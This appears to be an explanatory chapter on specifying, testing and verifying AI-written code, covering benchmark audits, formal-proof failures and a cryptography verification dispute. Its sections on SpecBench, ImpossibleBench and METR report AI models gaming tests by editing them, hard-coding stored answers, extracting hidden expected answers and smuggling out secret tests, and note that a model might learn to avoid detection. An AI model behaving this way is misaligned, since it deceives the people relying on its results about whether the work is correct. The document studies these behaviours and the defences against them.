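Programmers usually write down and test only some of what a program must do, so a program can meet every written condition and still be useless. Few programs have a specification as complete as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines and means the same thing to all mathematicians.

Suppose the invoice firm writes down only that the output must be in date order:

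```python
def in_order(result):
    return all(a.date <= b.date for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

This compares each invoice with the next one. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no invoices to compare. The missing condition is the one from the earlier check for lost invoices, that each must occur as often in the output as in the input:

```python
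def same_invoices(given, result):
    return Counter(given) == Counter(result)
```

Python's `Counter` records how often each item occurs. The firm needs both conditions, since a program that returns its input unsorted meets this one.

### Testing a specification

The firm can test a specification before anyone has written the program. It needs some inputs with known right outputs, which the specification must accept, and altered versions of those outputs, which it must reject. With numbers instead of invoices, the right output for the list 3, 1, 2, 1 is 1, 1, 2, 3. Three possible specifications give these verdicts:

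| Output | In order | In order, same items | Each item larger than the last, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 (right) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 2, 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 2, 1, 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The order condition alone rules out only one of the four wrong outputs, and adding the same-items condition rules out all four. The specification in the last column also rules out all four, but it rejects the right output too. No program could satisfy it for a list with a repeated number.

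In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean automatically translating what a user means into specifications that a computer can check, from single tests to complete mathematical descriptions of a program's behaviour. This is difficult partly because requests are ambiguous. Removing duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both, and a model may implement either without flagging the choice.

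Some specifications can't simply be run on an output, because they contain statements such as "for every number *x*". Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tests them symbolically, with software that tries to prove that a program meets its specification:

1. Take a test with known inputs and a known right output.
2. Write a dummy program that returns that output for those inputs.
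3. Ask the verifier to prove that the dummy program meets the specification. The proof should succeed.
4. Alter the output and ask again. The proof should now fail.

The specification's score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails. Lahiri argues that a failed proof is strong evidence here that the statement is false, because the verifier has already completed the proof for the right output and only one value has changed. A failed proof doesn't usually show that a statement is false, since the verifier may fail to prove a true one.

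One of his examples is a program that finds the numbers two lists have in common. GPT-4 had written a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification required that every number in the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Human reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right result is 4, 5. The specification rejected the altered result 6 but accepted 4 alone and 5 alone, and it scored 0.6. An empty list would also pass. Requiring that a number be in the result *if and only if* it occurs in both lists fixes the specification.

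Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in this collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the human labels, but it found three specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could pass by returning a huge number. In three other cases, the specification rejected a supposedly correct output that somebody had miscopied, such as 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5.

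As with mutation testing, a high score means only that the specification rejects the alterations somebody tried. Lahiri's tool made simple random alterations, such as dropping an item from a list. The method also depends on knowing the right outputs, which sometimes only the user knows.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, therefore asks the user. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks whether a particular result is right. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. Answering "no" rules out every program that keeps duplicates. Answering a few such questions is far less work than writing a specification. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

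Models can also write useful specifications without asking anyone. In work that Lahiri surveys, AI-written conditions on a function's output caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects.

### Tests that reject correct programs

When a project's only specification is its tests, an error in a test is also an error in the definition of correct. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that was until recently a standard measure of how well AI models write code. In each problem, a model reads a report of a fault in an open-source Python project and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes tests the model hasn't seen. The project's developers wrote most of those tests to go with their own fix.

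OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. |
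| The tests cover behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | The tests cover three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers one. |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the audit doesn't imply that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500. This selection also made it hard to find tests that accept wrong programs. Models will seem to solve a problem with such tests, so it probably won't be among the 138.

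A model that passes an unfair test may be remembering information about the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, though the description didn't. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and in July 2026 it audited that too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

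The best published score on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then at least 10% are both broken and passed, because the two shares add up to about 110%. A model might pass a broken task by guessing what the tests require or because it has memorized the original fix. The tests might also be too weak to detect that its program is wrong.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

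In the July audit, the agents and the researcher labelled 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks as having tests that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks. The two groups differed more on this label than on any other, perhaps because seeing what a test leaves out takes some imagination.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's visible tests reveal about the finished program. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time. The researchers hold back other tests that combine the same features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while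 a held-back test might need all three in one query. Each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the held-back ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pass rates on the two sets differed by 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap was at most 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

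In an extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. It instead wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up stored answers for the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent optimised for the tests at the expense of the real goal. That seems too broad, because an honest programmer who tests each feature separately can make mistakes when combining them, and the pass rates alone don't distinguish such mistakes from a table of stored answers. But someone deciding whether to accept the program should reject it in either case.

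### Tests that a system can exploit

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures deliberate exploitation by giving models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written requirements. It instructs the models to follow the requirements and not to change the tests. A solution that follows the requirements must fail the tests, so every pass violates the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test input, gave a different answer on a second call, or returned an object that Python treats as equal to anything.

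When a test wrongly rejects correct programs, an agent can pass it honestly only by guessing, much as in these experiments. Fixing such tests may therefore reduce cheating as well as false alarms.

Zhong and colleagues tried several other remedies:

- Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.
- Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not the other tricks.
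- Allowing a model to stop and report a faulty task reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- Clearer instructions reduced GPT-5's rate on one set of short problems from 92% to 1%.

These models are from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but newer models also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

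The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as success gives an estimate about 24 times as high as counting it as failure. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated, or too high, because METR may have missed some cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

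The tests alone would have given the 270 hours, because a test records only a pass. If a model can extract the expected answer, the miss rate, P(pass | failure present), approaches 1, and a pass is almost no evidence that the software is correct. A miss rate measured with planted faults no longer applies, because that measurement didn't account for a model finding the answers. For it to apply, testers have to keep the answers, the scoring program and the held-back tests where the model can't reach them.

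A lower rate of detected cheating in a later model wouldn't necessarily mean that the model cheats less. METR points out that it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

Another model can also check the code directly for cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was very good at this in clear cases, and that held-back tests added little. Their tasks were short programming problems, where stored answers are easy to spot. Zhong and colleagues also found that AI monitors worked better on short problems, detecting 86% to 89% of cheating, compared with only 42% to 65% in tasks based on SWE-bench. For a large program, held-back tests that combine features are probably a better use of effort.

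### Faults outside the proof

A formal proof covers every input its theorem mentions, including inputs that tests miss. But it applies to a formal description of the program, and a lot of software lies between that description and the user. For example, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) verifies cryptographic code written in Rust. One tool translates the code into Lean, a library supplies the specification, and AI systems write the proofs. If the translation were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof about a program that differs from the Rust code.

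lean-zip, a program for compressing files, shows where faults can remain. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. On its own, this would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged both times, but the project has other theorems about the compression format.

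*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a program that had been through formal verification. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation and didn't know about the verification. It used *fuzzers*, programs that generate large numbers of unusual inputs and watch for crashes. More than 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to two faults that the proofs didn't cover.

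One bug was in the part that opens ZIP files, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as billions of gigabytes. lean-zip didn't check the listed size, tried to reserve that much memory, and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the file.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for Lean programs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. It stored this total as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a file with a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes produced a total of 23 instead of 2⁶⁴ + 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more into them, which could overwrite other data. Lean (2026) fixed this in a release on 14 April, and the program now stops with an out-of-memory error.

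The clean runs are good evidence that lean-zip handles memory safely, but a fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect a file that decompresses to the wrong text. The theorems cover that failure. Fedchin et al., in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, recommend a similar combination of proof and testing. They test Dafny programs after verification because the compiler may contain errors and the specification written for an outside library may be wrong.

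### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, two groups of specialists disagreed publicly about how strong a guarantee "verified" had implied. libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, which has since moved its cryptographic engineering into a separate firm (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). The critics' posts now use the name CE Labs.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) objected to the claim that libcrux offered "the highest level of assurance" and reported faults in it and related libraries. In one of these libraries, a message counter returned to zero after reaching its limit, so the program would reuse a number that must be different for every message. This could let an attacker read or forge messages.

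Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He writes that proofs cover only certain modules, that the project documents which ones, and that users must also trust the compilers and other tools. The faults he discusses were in unverified code. In his experience, that is where faults usually are, so verification lets reviewers concentrate on a much smaller part of the program. He writes, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," and says the company is making its documentation more precise.

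Symbolic Software then went looking for some. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports two wrong specifications and a false statement in a proof. The simplest concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, which compresses numbers and later restores them. To restore a *d*-bit number *y*, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can do the rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the fraction:

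(3329*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, it gives 1664/2 = 832, but the right answer is 0. Testing the specification on this one known answer would have exposed the error. Symbolic Software claims the two formulas disagree on every input for five values of *d*. That is slightly too strong, because both give 0 for an input of 0 when *d* = 11.

The program used the right formula, so this error didn't harm users. But a correct program can't be validly proved to match an incorrect specification, so anyone who had tried to complete the proof would have found the mismatch. Symbolic Software reports that the build settings accepted the relevant proof without checking it, while the documentation listed the module as fully verified. The false statement in a proof, that 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit, also survived because it wasn't checked,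 since the project skipped slow files by default.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) is Symbolic Software's fullest account and describes thirteen faults. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and the other four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed considerably in how they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs routinely.

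Both sides agree that most of the faults were outside the verified code. Bhargavan made his statement before Symbolic Software reported the specification errors, but he includes similar errors in an older library among the bugs he lists in his post. If Symbolic Software's account of the build settings is right, it has the stronger case on whether "verified" was accurate, because a proof that nobody runs provides no assurance. Symbolic Software also alleges that the company blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. Bhargavan doesn't discuss this in his post, but he asks reviewers to be constructive and patient.

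### Accepting AI-written code

For the invoice program, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write down what must hold before the agent starts. The output must be in date order and contain each invoice the right number of times, and the original records must stay unchanged. The firm also has to decide what should happen to an invoice without a date and to a damaged file.
2. Test these conditions on a few lists that the bookkeeper has sorted, and on altered copies. Ask her about any case where two readings of the request give different results, such as two identical invoices from the same day.
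3. Hold some tests back. Give the agent the written conditions, some read-only tests, and a way to report a test it thinks is wrong. The held-back tests should combine difficulties, for instance a list with a repeated invoice, an undated one, and dates on either side of New Year. Run them where the agent can't read or change them.
4. Probe whatever the tests and proofs leave out, such as the code that opens the firm's files. Try an empty file, one that stops halfway, and one that claims to be far larger than it is. If there are formal proofs, rerun all of them and confirm that the settings don't skip any.
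5. Review the code. A reader can now concentrate on what the earlier steps may have missed, such as answers stored for particular inputs, changes to the test files, or a feature nobody asked for.

The specification comes first because its mistakes carry over into the tests and proofs. Review comes last because it takes the most time from skilled people, and there is little point reviewing a program that the held-back tests will reject. If the reviewer finds a new failure, the firm adds a condition to the specification and retests the specification, then writes new held-back tests for the repaired program.
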